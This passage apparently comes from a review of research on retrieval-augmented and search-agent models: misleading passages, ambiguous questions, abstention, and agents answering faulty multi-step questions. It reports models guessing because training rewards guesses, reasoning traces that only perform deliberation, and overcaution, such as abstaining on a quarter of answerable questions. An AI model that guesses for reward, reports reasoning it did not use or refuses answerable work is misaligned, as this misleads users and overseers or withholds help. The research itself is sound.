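where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and the fitting process chooses a, b and c. Take invented values of −2, 3 and 1, with a threshold of 0.6. An answer with confidence 0.7 scores 0.75 if the context is sufficient, and the user sees it. With insufficient context it scores 0.52, and the system abstains. At confidence 0.95, however, an answer scores 0.70 even with insufficient context and gets through. This is how the method keeps some of the right answers that a blanket rule would lose.

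Adding the label raised the share of right answers among those shown by 2–10%, compared with filtering on confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma on Musique, where it was right only 18.4% of the time, the label's fitted weight was zero, so the method added nothing.

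Neither signal is much use against a misreading. If the context covers only the 2014 *Annie*, the model is likely to be confident and FLAMe to label the context sufficient, so the answer gets a high score. Splitting the context adds another weakness, because FLAMe rates each chunk separately. One chunk that names Wallis is enough for a "sufficient" label, even if the next chunk names Alicia Morton. A rater that can read the whole context would avoid this second problem.

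### Clean, mixed and misleading passages

Since a plausible answer need not be true, a false passage can also be sufficient context. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested what happens when such a passage contradicts something the model already knows. The study asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models, 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49.

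Each model then answered again with three passages in its prompt. The clean passages came from Wikipedia. Llama wrote the misleading ones, under instructions to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The parametric override rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from memory but got wrong with passages. In one example, a model answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed the figure to 97 billion with two misleading passages.

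The table gives the override rates, with the number of wrong answers they imply in brackets. Llama's rates fit a total of 48 questions, not the 49 that Yigit-Sert reports.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| Two clean, one misleading | 0.419 (31) | 0.479 (23) |
| One clean, two misleading | 0.459 (34) | 0.583 (28) |
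| Three misleading | 0.568 (42) | 0.563 (27) |

The most puzzling result is in the first row, where GPT-4o apparently lost more than a third of its correct answers after reading accurate passages. This is probably partly because the passages often lacked the answer. Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia using the question together with its correct answer, kept three or four sentences from each of the best matches, and assumed that they contained the fact. The scoring also counted any reply that did not state the correct fact as an error, so if GPT-4o rightly held back by saying that the passages did not settle the question, the reply still counted as an override.

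The study's second measure supports this explanation. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each answer by hand as 0 (uncertain or hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). Confidence inflation is the average score of the wrong answers in one condition minus the average for wrong answers with clean passages. With three misleading passages, it was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama. Since no average can exceed 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged less than 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 must have scored 0. Most of the "overrides" in the first row were therefore hedged replies, which would have given the user some warning.

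The inflation figures may therefore not show that misleading text makes a model more confident in an answer it would have got wrong anyway. Most replies in the clean condition were hedged, and the passages may have lacked the answer, whereas most replies in the misleading condition firmly repeated a false answer from the passage. The finding still matters for silent failures, because the false passages seem to have made models assert an answer instead of showing doubt.

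The study has other weaknesses. Each average is based on 20 to 42 wrong answers, and the study doesn't report that a second person checked the confidence scores. GPT-4o made 14 more errors with three misleading passages than with three clean ones, and Llama made 7 more. Statistical tests showed that accuracy varied across the four conditions for both models, but the data can't establish a point at which misleading text starts to determine the answers.

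### Why documents have this effect

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make models more confident, but they did not test this. A later experiment on legal questions counts against the broadest version of this idea. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria to four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, which are much newer than the models in the Google study. For each question, the researchers removed the passage with the answer and everything else on that topic from the same source, then filled the prompt with ten other passages.

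The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the ten passages were random, but only 73.8% to 76.8% of the time when the passages came from any of three search methods that find closely related text. Adding passages had little effect unless they looked relevant. This is a problem for retrieval systems because the retriever's job is to find text that looks relevant.

Related text also made the models less likely to answer when they should have. They attempted 81.2% of questions when the prompt held only the passage with the answer, but between 70% and 75% when a search method added nine related passages. So related text seems to make answerable and unanswerable questions harder for models to tell apart, rather than simply pushing them towards answering.

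The prompt can have a much larger effect. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their average grade is enough, when the material doesn't mention grades. With a prompt that only introduced the material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. However, Llama now also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

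This pilot had 30 cases, all written by one person, and a language model judged the answers. A stronger judge found somewhat more unsupported claims, but the drop was just as steep, from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The instruction did not remove subtler errors, such as answering a question about using a bot with a flat "No" when the material stated that many job sites prohibit them. The stronger judge found such added claims in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

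The prompt in the Google study limited the models to the search results, but it also called for "an accurate and concise answer", required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and never mentioned the option of declining. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from the wording. The two small models in the training experiment offer a fairer comparison, because their prompts offered "I don't know" as an option both with and without documents. Under these prompts, before any training, right answers replaced most of the abstentions lost when documents were added. On Musique, documents lowered Llama's abstention by 22.8 points, raising right answers by 16.8 points and wrong answers by 6.0. On HotpotQA, Llama's wrong answers fell slightly with documents, and Mistral 7B gave fewer wrong answers with documents on both sets.

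These figures also show why a model might learn to answer from partial evidence. Such answers are often correct, and a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing. Still, the prompt is unlikely to be the only cause. Models seem to ask fewer clarifying questions when documents are present, and in some newer systems a search can turn a correct refusal into an answer.

An instruction to abstain also has a limit that matters more for misreadings. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on 1,000 questions from two public sets. The models had to choose "answer" or "abstain" in every reply. When the prompt told them to abstain if information was missing, and contained only highly ranked passages without the answer, they answered at most 1% of the time. Related text evidently does little to make models answer short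 factual questions when declining is an explicit option.

Setiawan then changed the answer in a genuine passage. For a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" while the rest of the passage stayed the same. With the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. The context did contain a definite answer, so the instruction to abstain did not apply. A page about the wrong *Annie* poses the same difficulty, although everything on it is true. Larger models may do better, but Setiawan did not test any.

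Comparing the answer with what the model remembers offers some protection. When Setiawan had each model answer again without documents and abstain if its two answers conflicted, the rate fell to 13.3%, but the models also abstained on about half of the questions they had answered correctly from good passages. A second version used a separate model to check the passages against the remembered answer, and it rejected fewer correct answers. But on one of the question sets, every answer that Llama gave to a misleading passage under this check was wrong, because its remembered answer contained the same mistake as the passage.

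## Do models recognise an ambiguous question, and do they say so?

"Who played Annie?" has several answers, because the user may mean any of three films. If the retrieved passages cover only one of them, checking the passages won't show this. A model trained on text about all three could still recognise the ambiguity from the question, then ask which film the user means, or at least name the film in its answer.

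In May 2026, Su and Cardie tested whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they act on it. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues released in 2020. The dataset pairs questions people asked Google with Wikipedia passages. For each reading of an ambiguous question, it also gives a more specific rewrite and its answer. The sample had 425 unambiguous questions and 575 ambiguous ones, with about 4.3 rewrites each. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities into six types, plus "other".

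| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with one name | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several unrelated characters) |
| Version | Which version of one work | "Who played Annie?" |
| Scope | How broad or narrow the answer should be | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front or a battle) |
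| Semantic | What the words mean | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (different dates in the US and UK) |

When models correctly called a question ambiguous, their explanations cited identity and version more often than people's did, and scope much less often.

### How often the models asked

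Su and Cardie tested ten models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude models from Anthropic and two small Qwen2.5 models. The main text lists the Claude models as version 3.5 but an appendix table lists them as version 4.5, so it is unclear which they used. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Each model answered the questions with and without the passages, and GPT-5 nano labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or a combination.

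The models typically answered more than 95% of questions, though a few answered less often, and they refused fewer than 2% of the original questions. They rarely asked for clarification on ambiguous questions, and adding passages made this rarer. Without passages, Claude Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, and no OpenAI model asked more than 0.7% of the time. With passages, Claude Haiku's rate fell to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, or from about 13 questions to 2.

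Haiku also chose poorly when to ask for clarification. Without passages, it asked on 5.4% of the unambiguous questions, slightly more often than on the ambiguous ones. With passages, it asked on 0.5% of the unambiguous questions, so most of the clarification requests it stopped making for these questions were unnecessary.

The models rarely asked for clarification in these results, but their answers could still have shown which meaning they assumed. For example, "In the 2014 film, it was Quvenzhané Wallis" would be labelled a plain answer, although the user can see which film the model assumed. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. An appendix table reports accuracy under an unexplained setting named "refuse_if_ambiguous". If the setting allowed models to refuse, GPT-4.1 seems to have done so rarely, because it still answered 52.0% of the ambiguous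 questions correctly without passages, compared with 53.2% in the main test.

GPT-5 nano's labels are also slightly inconsistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to the ambiguous questions as giving an answer, and almost none as refusing or asking anything, so about 99% should have counted as answers and nothing else. It gave that label to only 91.7%. This gap is larger than any of the clarification rates, so small differences between models mean little, but it doesn't change the finding that direct answers dominated.

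### How well they recognised ambiguity

In a separate test, the prompt defined an ambiguous question and told the model to judge whether each question was ambiguous, explain why and list the possible readings. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models labelled ambiguous, without and with passages. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on ambiguous and on unambiguous questions, calculated here from Su and Cardie's results.

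| Model | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions | Specific rewrites | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0 → 26.8 | 5.9 → 8.9 | 5.7 → 13.0 | 54.6 → 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 → 62.4 | 61.9 → 35.8 | 65.4 → 53.9 | 59.2 → 63.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 → 74.8 | 51.8 → 47.5 | 52.2 → 56.0 | 61.9 → 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 → 64.0 | 30.4 → 29.6 | 37.1 → 46.7 | 62.2 → 67.2 |

Balanced accuracy matters here because a model can score well on ambiguous questions by calling most questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would be right on 57.5% of this sample, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-4 called almost every question unambiguous. Claude Sonnet had the highest balanced accuracy of the ten models, 67.2% with passages, and several others were within a few points of chance.

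Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguous questions but don't say so. There is strong evidence that they don't say so, since GPT-4.1 labelled three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when told to judge them, yet asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. The evidence that models recognise ambiguity is weaker, because GPT-4.1 also labelled as ambiguous about half of the unambiguous questions and about half of the questions rewritten to remove the ambiguity. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for about 654 of the 1,000 questions, about 220 of which were unambiguous.

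Some of these false alarms may be correct. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is a Clarification?* that AmbigQA's annotations are often incomplete or wrong, and they made a corrected set of 100 questions for their own tests. A model that found a second reading the annotators had missed would lose credit. The models may recognise ambiguity better than these scores suggest, though probably not well enough to justify asking a clarifying question every time they judge a question ambiguous. A model's internal activations might hold a clearer signal of ambiguity than its stated judgement.

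Passages had a mixed effect on these judgements. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat passages as a cue that a question is answerable. GPT-4o fits this explanation well, because with passages it called far fewer questions of every kind ambiguous. But such a cue alone would not explain why passages raised balanced accuracy for nine of the ten models, or why seven of the ten called more of the rewrites ambiguous when they had passages. Passages that mention other versions of a work might make even a specific question look ambiguous.

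### Readings the model does not know

A model can miss an ambiguity because it has learned only one of the answers. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid answers world ambiguity, and the set that a particular model can supply model ambiguity. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has one answer to give, although the question is just as ambiguous for the user.

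Models usually seem to know the answers to only some readings of an ambiguous question. In Su and Cardie's tests without passages, the best model answered every rewrite of the question correctly for only 21.6% of the ambiguous questions. With passages, the highest figure was 24.7%.

Tang and colleagues developed CircleClar, a method for estimating which answers a model can supply. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. CircleClar keeps the answer only if the model reliably returns to it. For example, it would keep "Holloway" if the model proposed that answer, wrote a question about the 1967 film and reliably answered "Holloway" again.

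The assistant abstains if no answers survive, answers if one does, and asks for clarification if two or more do. This worked better overall than having the model choose among the three actions directly, even when the prompt spelled out the same rule. But if the model can answer only for the 2016 film, "Scarlett Johansson" is the correct response under this rule, even though a user who meant the 1967 film gets no warning. The method also cannot detect a mistake that a model makes consistently.

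Larger models need less help to list the alternatives. Tang and colleagues asked each model once for all plausible answers to each of the 100 corrected questions, then compared its list with the answers it could give when the question was specific. GPT-5.5 scored 68 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missing and invalid answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored 59, and the small model Qwen3-4B scored 23. GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right set of answers for 35% of the questions.

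### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Some models write out a long reasoning trace before their final answer, and doubts can appear there first. The largest study of how these models handle unanswerable questions is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project first released in June 2025. It combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and provides the vet's prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

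The questions cover six situations: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues count a model as abstaining if it declines to answer, asks for clarification, points out a false premise, or gives an answer for each possible reading. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

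Two reasoning models abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than the ordinary models from which developers had made them, in a comparison meant to isolate the effect of training for reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points. The reasoning models sometimes invented the missing information, although both were more accurate than their counterparts on answerable questions. Size made little difference, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all abstained on 64% to 68% of the unanswerable questions.

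Kirichenko and colleagues also had their automatic judge, a small Llama model, assess both the reasoning traces and the final answers. The models expressed doubt more often in the traces than in the answers, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt. But doubt in a trace is an unreliable warning, because including the traces also produced more false alarms on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which its developers had trained to stop and criticise its own work.

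Some features of the test may have affected the size of the drop. The software stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced an answer. The cutoff is unlikely to be the main cause, because letting s1.1 reason for longer generally left abstention unchanged or lowered it. For s1.1, the software also added the words "Final Answer:", which encourage a definite reply. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies, but its prompt included the correct label for each question, which could have influenced its verdicts.

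*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer open models, found the same problem under fairer conditions. The models, which came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were allowed up to 10,000 tokens and were told that information might be missing and that they should then abstain. The reasoning versions had a much larger gap between their accuracy on answerable questions and their success at abstaining than ordinary versions of the same models. They identified what was missing within about the first quarter of the trace, but often kept reasoning.

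People did better at abstaining than every reasoning model in that study, and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. But the comparison favours people, because the 83 participants whose results counted chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies and had to raise the problem without being prompted.

A likely reason models guess instead of admitting ignorance is the way developers reward them during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes example traces from small models trained this way. In one, the model works on a geometry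 problem, calls it complicated and ends, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." Rewards that also give some credit for a safe fallback can change this behaviour.

The size of the effect may vary between training methods. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The final stage, which used rewards of this kind, lowered abstention by only 1 point in the larger model and 2 points in the smaller one, far less than the average drop of 24 points. Other parts of reasoning training may therefore also contribute to the larger drop.

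A trace also may not be a reliable record of what the model had decided at each point. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open models and found that a model had often settled on an answer before the trace reached it, and the trace then continued as if the question were still open. Doubt in the trace can still be a useful warning, but users who see only the answer miss it. When *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of evidence, expressions of uncertainty peaked near the middle of the trace and were more common there when the final answer was wrong.

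These studies provide only indirect evidence about ambiguous questions like "Who played Annie?". Only one of the six situations in AbstentionBench involves an unclear intention. Kirichenko and colleagues also left out a set of questions whose answers depend on an unstated date, because such questions have several answers rather than none.

### What newer models do

More recent results suggest that models now differ greatly in how readily they ask or decline. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first question came late, on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. These tasks were very different from short factual questions, so the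 results don't show how often the same models would ask about *Annie*.

How often a model declines to answer doesn't show how well it can tell when the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined only 0.2% of the time, compared with 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that declining was the best response. The models declined more often, but only by about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

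Models can also be too cautious when they have documents to answer from. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained every time its documents contradicted each other, which many other models failed to do. But it abstained on 25.9% of questions that its documents answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of robot commands that a system should question or refuse, a cautionary prompt raised GPT-5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from about 12% to 82%. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a prompt that described when to abstain, and it caused few additional needless abstentions. A low rate of asking or declining under a standard prompt may therefore partly reflect how the model interprets its task.

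### When a guess is better than a question

Answering a clarifying question takes the user time, even when the model would have guessed correctly. In a hypothetical example, 100 people ask who played Annie, and 80 of them mean the 2014 film. If the assistant asks every user which film they mean, all 100 have to send another message. If it replies "In the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis played Annie", only the other 20 need to write again, but any of them who don't notice the year will leave with the wrong name.

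That is probably a good trade-off for a film question. It would be a bad one for the dog in the AbstentionBench example, because if the assistant assumed the wrong weight and nobody noticed, the dose could harm the animal. The assistant should ask for the dog's weight before giving a dose.

Stating the assumption also suits a model that recognises ambiguity poorly. If GPT-4.1 wrongly judges that a question is ambiguous, a clarifying question wastes the user's time, but a few extra words naming the film do no harm. The model can also include those words without recognising the ambiguity. If its passages cover only the 2014 film, it can still put the year in the answer, and a user who meant a different film can spot the mismatch. Developers could make this the default for factual answers, although the studies of clarifying questions here did not test how often users notice such details.

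When a question has only a few possible meanings, the assistant can cover them all. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trains a model to ask for clarification in RAG systems, and the model's reply depends on how many meanings appear in the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation. If there are two or three, it gives each one with a brief description or answer, so for *Annie* it would name all three actresses. If there are roughly four to eight, it lists them without answering. If there are more, it asks an open question. This works only if the retriever finds the alternatives or they have already come up in the conversation.

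A clarifying question is worth asking if the user can answer it and the answer will change the result. In *AQuA* (2026), two small models trained to handle ambiguous questions about images answered 80% and 73% of 100 highly ambiguous cases correctly after receiving one hint. GPT-5 wrote the hints to resolve the ambiguity, so the results show the value of a good reply from the user, not how often the models' own questions would get one.

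*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested how useful models' clarifying questions were. Before a long search, models asked one question of a simulated user, who could answer only from a written description of what they wanted. About two-thirds of the questions got the reply "unknown". Questions about a city or region did worst. They made up about half of Gemini's questions, and 87% of them got no useful answer. Real users might have answered more of them, since people usually know where they are, but their location would not always have mattered to the search.

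## Do assistants that search step by step stop when a question is faulty?

To answer "Where was the actress who played Annie born?", a search agent has to identify the actress and then look up her birthplace. If it settles on Quvenzhané Wallis without noticing that there are three films, the second step still goes smoothly, because her birthplace is easy to find and cite. The reply may be just the name of a city. A user who meant Alicia Morton is then even less likely to spot the error than with the one-step question, because the answer leaves out the actress's name.

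Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested whether agents stop at such faults by giving ten models 889 multi-step questions that have no proper answer. The fault can come at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain, and the open model Kimi K2.6 responded differently in three runs, one for each position. One question, with the fault at the end, asked who will host, in 2050, the sporting event that Cuba joined in 1900. Kimi worked out that the event was the Olympics and replied that nobody knows the 2050 host. Another, with the fault at the start, asked how to value the asset behind the next big economic bubble to burst. Nobody can know which asset that will be, but Kimi described a valuation method without addressing this. The third, with the fault in the middle, asked Kimi to identify a bacterium that removes cadmium from its surroundings, then say which farming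 method would change most if people ever used it widely to clean fields. Kimi identified the bacterium correctly, then answered "paddy rice cultivation" as if the future effect were a known fact.

Each fact an agent finds makes the question look sounder, and the steps after the faulty one give it something else to search for. Xie, Sun and colleagues suggest that agents are pushed to complete the chain of steps by the evidence they have already gathered and the work they have already done. They did not test this explanation separately, but an earlier study gives it some support.

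*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used 1,188 mostly simpler questions, half of them unanswerable. Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention seemed to depend heavily on the retrieved documents. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents appeared to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. The questions were grouped by what the models happened to retrieve, so the groups may also have differed in difficulty. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, since reference works mostly record what people know.

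Success on earlier questions also seems to affect whether a model abstains on later ones. In simulated conversations, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but not after a series of unanswerable ones.

### How the multi-step test worked

Xie, Sun and colleagues started with single unanswerable questions from existing collections. They followed links between Wikipedia pages to find facts that could lead up to each question or follow from it, and a language model combined the question and these facts into one natural-sounding question of two to five steps. Of the 889 questions, 486 had a false premise, 317 asked for something unknown and 86 were underspecified. The fault came at the end in 442, in the middle in 231 and at the start in 216.

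Each model answered every question once without search and once with a search tool. Each search returned three documents from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model could search up to eight times. The prompt contained only the question, with no advice about declining to answer.

A model halted correctly if it identified the actual fault in the question and declined, asked for clarification or qualified its reply. It produced a hallucinated completion if it treated the question as sound and answered it. It reached search exhaustion if it used all eight searches without returning a final reply. In the few remaining cases, the model declined but gave a vague or mistaken reason.

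In the table, each arrow points from the result without search to the result with search. "Overturned" is the share of initially correct halts that were no longer correct halts with search, and "rescued" is the share of initial failures that became correct halts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct halting | Hallucinated completion | Search exhaustion | Overturned | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
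| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 → 25.2 | 68.8 → 72.7 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 → 26.8 | 47.4 → 46.7 | 23.3 | 42.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 → 42.9 | 52.9 → 50.6 | 4.6 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5 → 29.5 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 6.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 → 16.2 | 47.2 → 26.1 | 54.8 | 67.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8 → 24.0 | 58.7 → 39.9 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5 → 18.7 | 60.6 → 39.4 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 4.2 |
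| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6 → 17.0 | 64.2 → 35.1 | 47.0 | 56.6 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1 → 15.6 | 72.0 → 32.5 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 → 13.8 | 74.6 → 35.5 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 6.7 |

With search, the best model stopped correctly on only 42.9% of the questions. Nine of the ten models did worse with search than without it.

The overturned and rescued rates are not directly comparable because there were more initial failures than successes. Without search, GPT-5.4 halted correctly on about 253 questions. Search overturned about 92 of these correct halts and rescued about 63 other questions, a net loss of about 29. For Qwen3.5-397B, rescues slightly outnumbered losses. Each model had only one run in each mode, so some changes in either direction may be due to chance.

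With search, hallucinated completions fell for eight of the ten models, most sharply for those that often ran out of searches, so a correct halt did not always become a wrong answer. When Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches, it returned no answer, and the user could see the failure. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out, so nearly all its failures reached the user as answers.

In one case, search overturned Kimi K2.5's correct objection to a question. The question asked for the most valuable team in the league that Bo Jackson's current team plays in. Without search, the model pointed out that Jackson retired in the 1990s. With search, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and named the most valuable team in their league.

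### Where the fault was, and what kind

Every model correctly stopped most often when the fault was in the last step. GPT-5.4 did so on 38.5% of those questions, compared with 16.7% when the fault was in the first step and 7.8% when it was in the middle. Part of the gap may come from the number of steps, since a question with a fault in the middle needs at least three, and GPT-5.4's rate fell from 38.2% on two-step questions to 19.0% on three-step ones. But when the last step is faulty, the user is also asking about the fault directly, rather than about something later in the chain.

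The rate of correct halting also varied with the kind of fault. Across the models, it ranged from 17.1% to 59.0% for false premises, from 11.0% to 27.4% for unknown answers, and from 1.2% to 11.6% for underspecified questions. A search can find a page that contradicts a false premise, but not one that shows the user forgot to mention a year. There were only 86 underspecified questions, so 1.2% and 11.6% represent one and ten correct halts.

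Search can make an underspecified question look as if it has been clarified. In one example, a user asks which convergence criteria "we" had to meet when "we" adopted the euro instead of the pound, and how this relates to a benchmark in the sterling money market. The answer depends on which country the user means. The agent, Qwen3.5-397B, found pages that explain the Maastricht criteria, the economic conditions for joining the euro, well. Because the mention of sterling also suggests Britain, the model answered as if "we" were the British. None of the pages could have identified the user's country. Britain never adopted the euro, but Ireland and Cyprus both gave up currencies called the pound to do so, so an Irish or Cypriot user could sensibly have asked the first half of the question.

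The model also assumed Britain without search, so search did not cause this error. In that run, it corrected the false premise that its own assumption had created, but still supplied the criteria and the benchmark. Xie, Sun and colleagues counted this as a hallucinated completion because they fail any reply that ends up answering the question as valid, even if it discusses uncertainty. A British reader could still have learned from that reply which country the model had assumed. The hallucination rates therefore include some replies that warned the user, and they overstate how often models fail silently.

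Agents that write long reports fill gaps in a similar way. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, most often the scope, such as a period or place. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents, one of which ran on GPT-5.4. The reports met the need behind the original question less well, but their citations supported the text about as often as before. The agents had trouble recognising that something was missing, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking.

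### Do the models see the fault and answer anyway?

With search on, the models in the multi-step test usually named the right fault when they declined to answer. The share of refusals that did so ranged from 84.7% to 98.4% across models. GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate of correct halting, but 123 of its 125 refusals gave the right reason. Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to not answering, rather than working out what is wrong with the question.

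That conclusion goes further than these figures allow, because refusals are a selected sample. GLM-5.1 declined only 125 of 889 questions, presumably those where the fault was easiest to detect. Even if most of those refusals were right, that doesn't show that the model detected the faults in the other questions and answered anyway.

Other results from the same experiment provide a better test. For every search run that ended in a reply, an automatic judge looked for the earliest point at which a retrieved page or the model's own words made the fault clear. It found such a point in 40.7% of GPT-5.4's runs, or about 361. About 224 of these must be runs in which the model correctly stopped, since naming the fault counts as making it clear. So there were at most 137 runs in which the fault became clear and the model still failed. GPT-5.4 produced about 646 hallucinated completions, so at least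 509 of them, or 79%, contained no visible sign that the model had come across the fault. The same calculation gives minimum shares of 62% to 84% for the ten models.

Most wrong answers therefore seem to occur because the model didn't notice the fault, rather than because it noticed but didn't commit to that judgment. The calculation can't confirm this, because a model may detect a fault without writing about it. The researchers had also switched off the models' thinking modes, which left less text in which doubt could appear.

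However, the models sometimes fail to stop even when they can evidently recognise the fault. For each model, 13% to 28% of its failures with search (calculated from the table) were on questions where it had correctly stopped without search. When a retrieved page made the fault clear, the models still searched further and then answered in 15.8% to 42.4% of runs.

GPT-5.4 did not stop when asked about the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. Its first search showed that the scientist was Isaac Newton, who had no pop hits. It then generated about 15,000 more tokens, switched from Newton to the singer Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic". As in lazy grounding, it gave a correct answer to a related question instead.

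### How far to trust the figures

The judge was GLM-5.1, which was also one of the ten models tested. A person who labelled 86 replies without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 75 of them (87.2%). Agreement on whether a search run had exposed the fault was higher, at 41 of 43. In a separate check of 89 questions, 80 (89.9%) met the main quality criteria. The other nine had problems such as incoherent wording or a wrong description of the fault, so a model may occasionally have lost credit for a reasonable reply.

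The old copy of Wikipedia seems to have mattered little. When the researchers reran Qwen3.5-397B with a 2019 copy, which matched the source of the questions, its rate of correct halting rose only from 42.9% to 44.4%.

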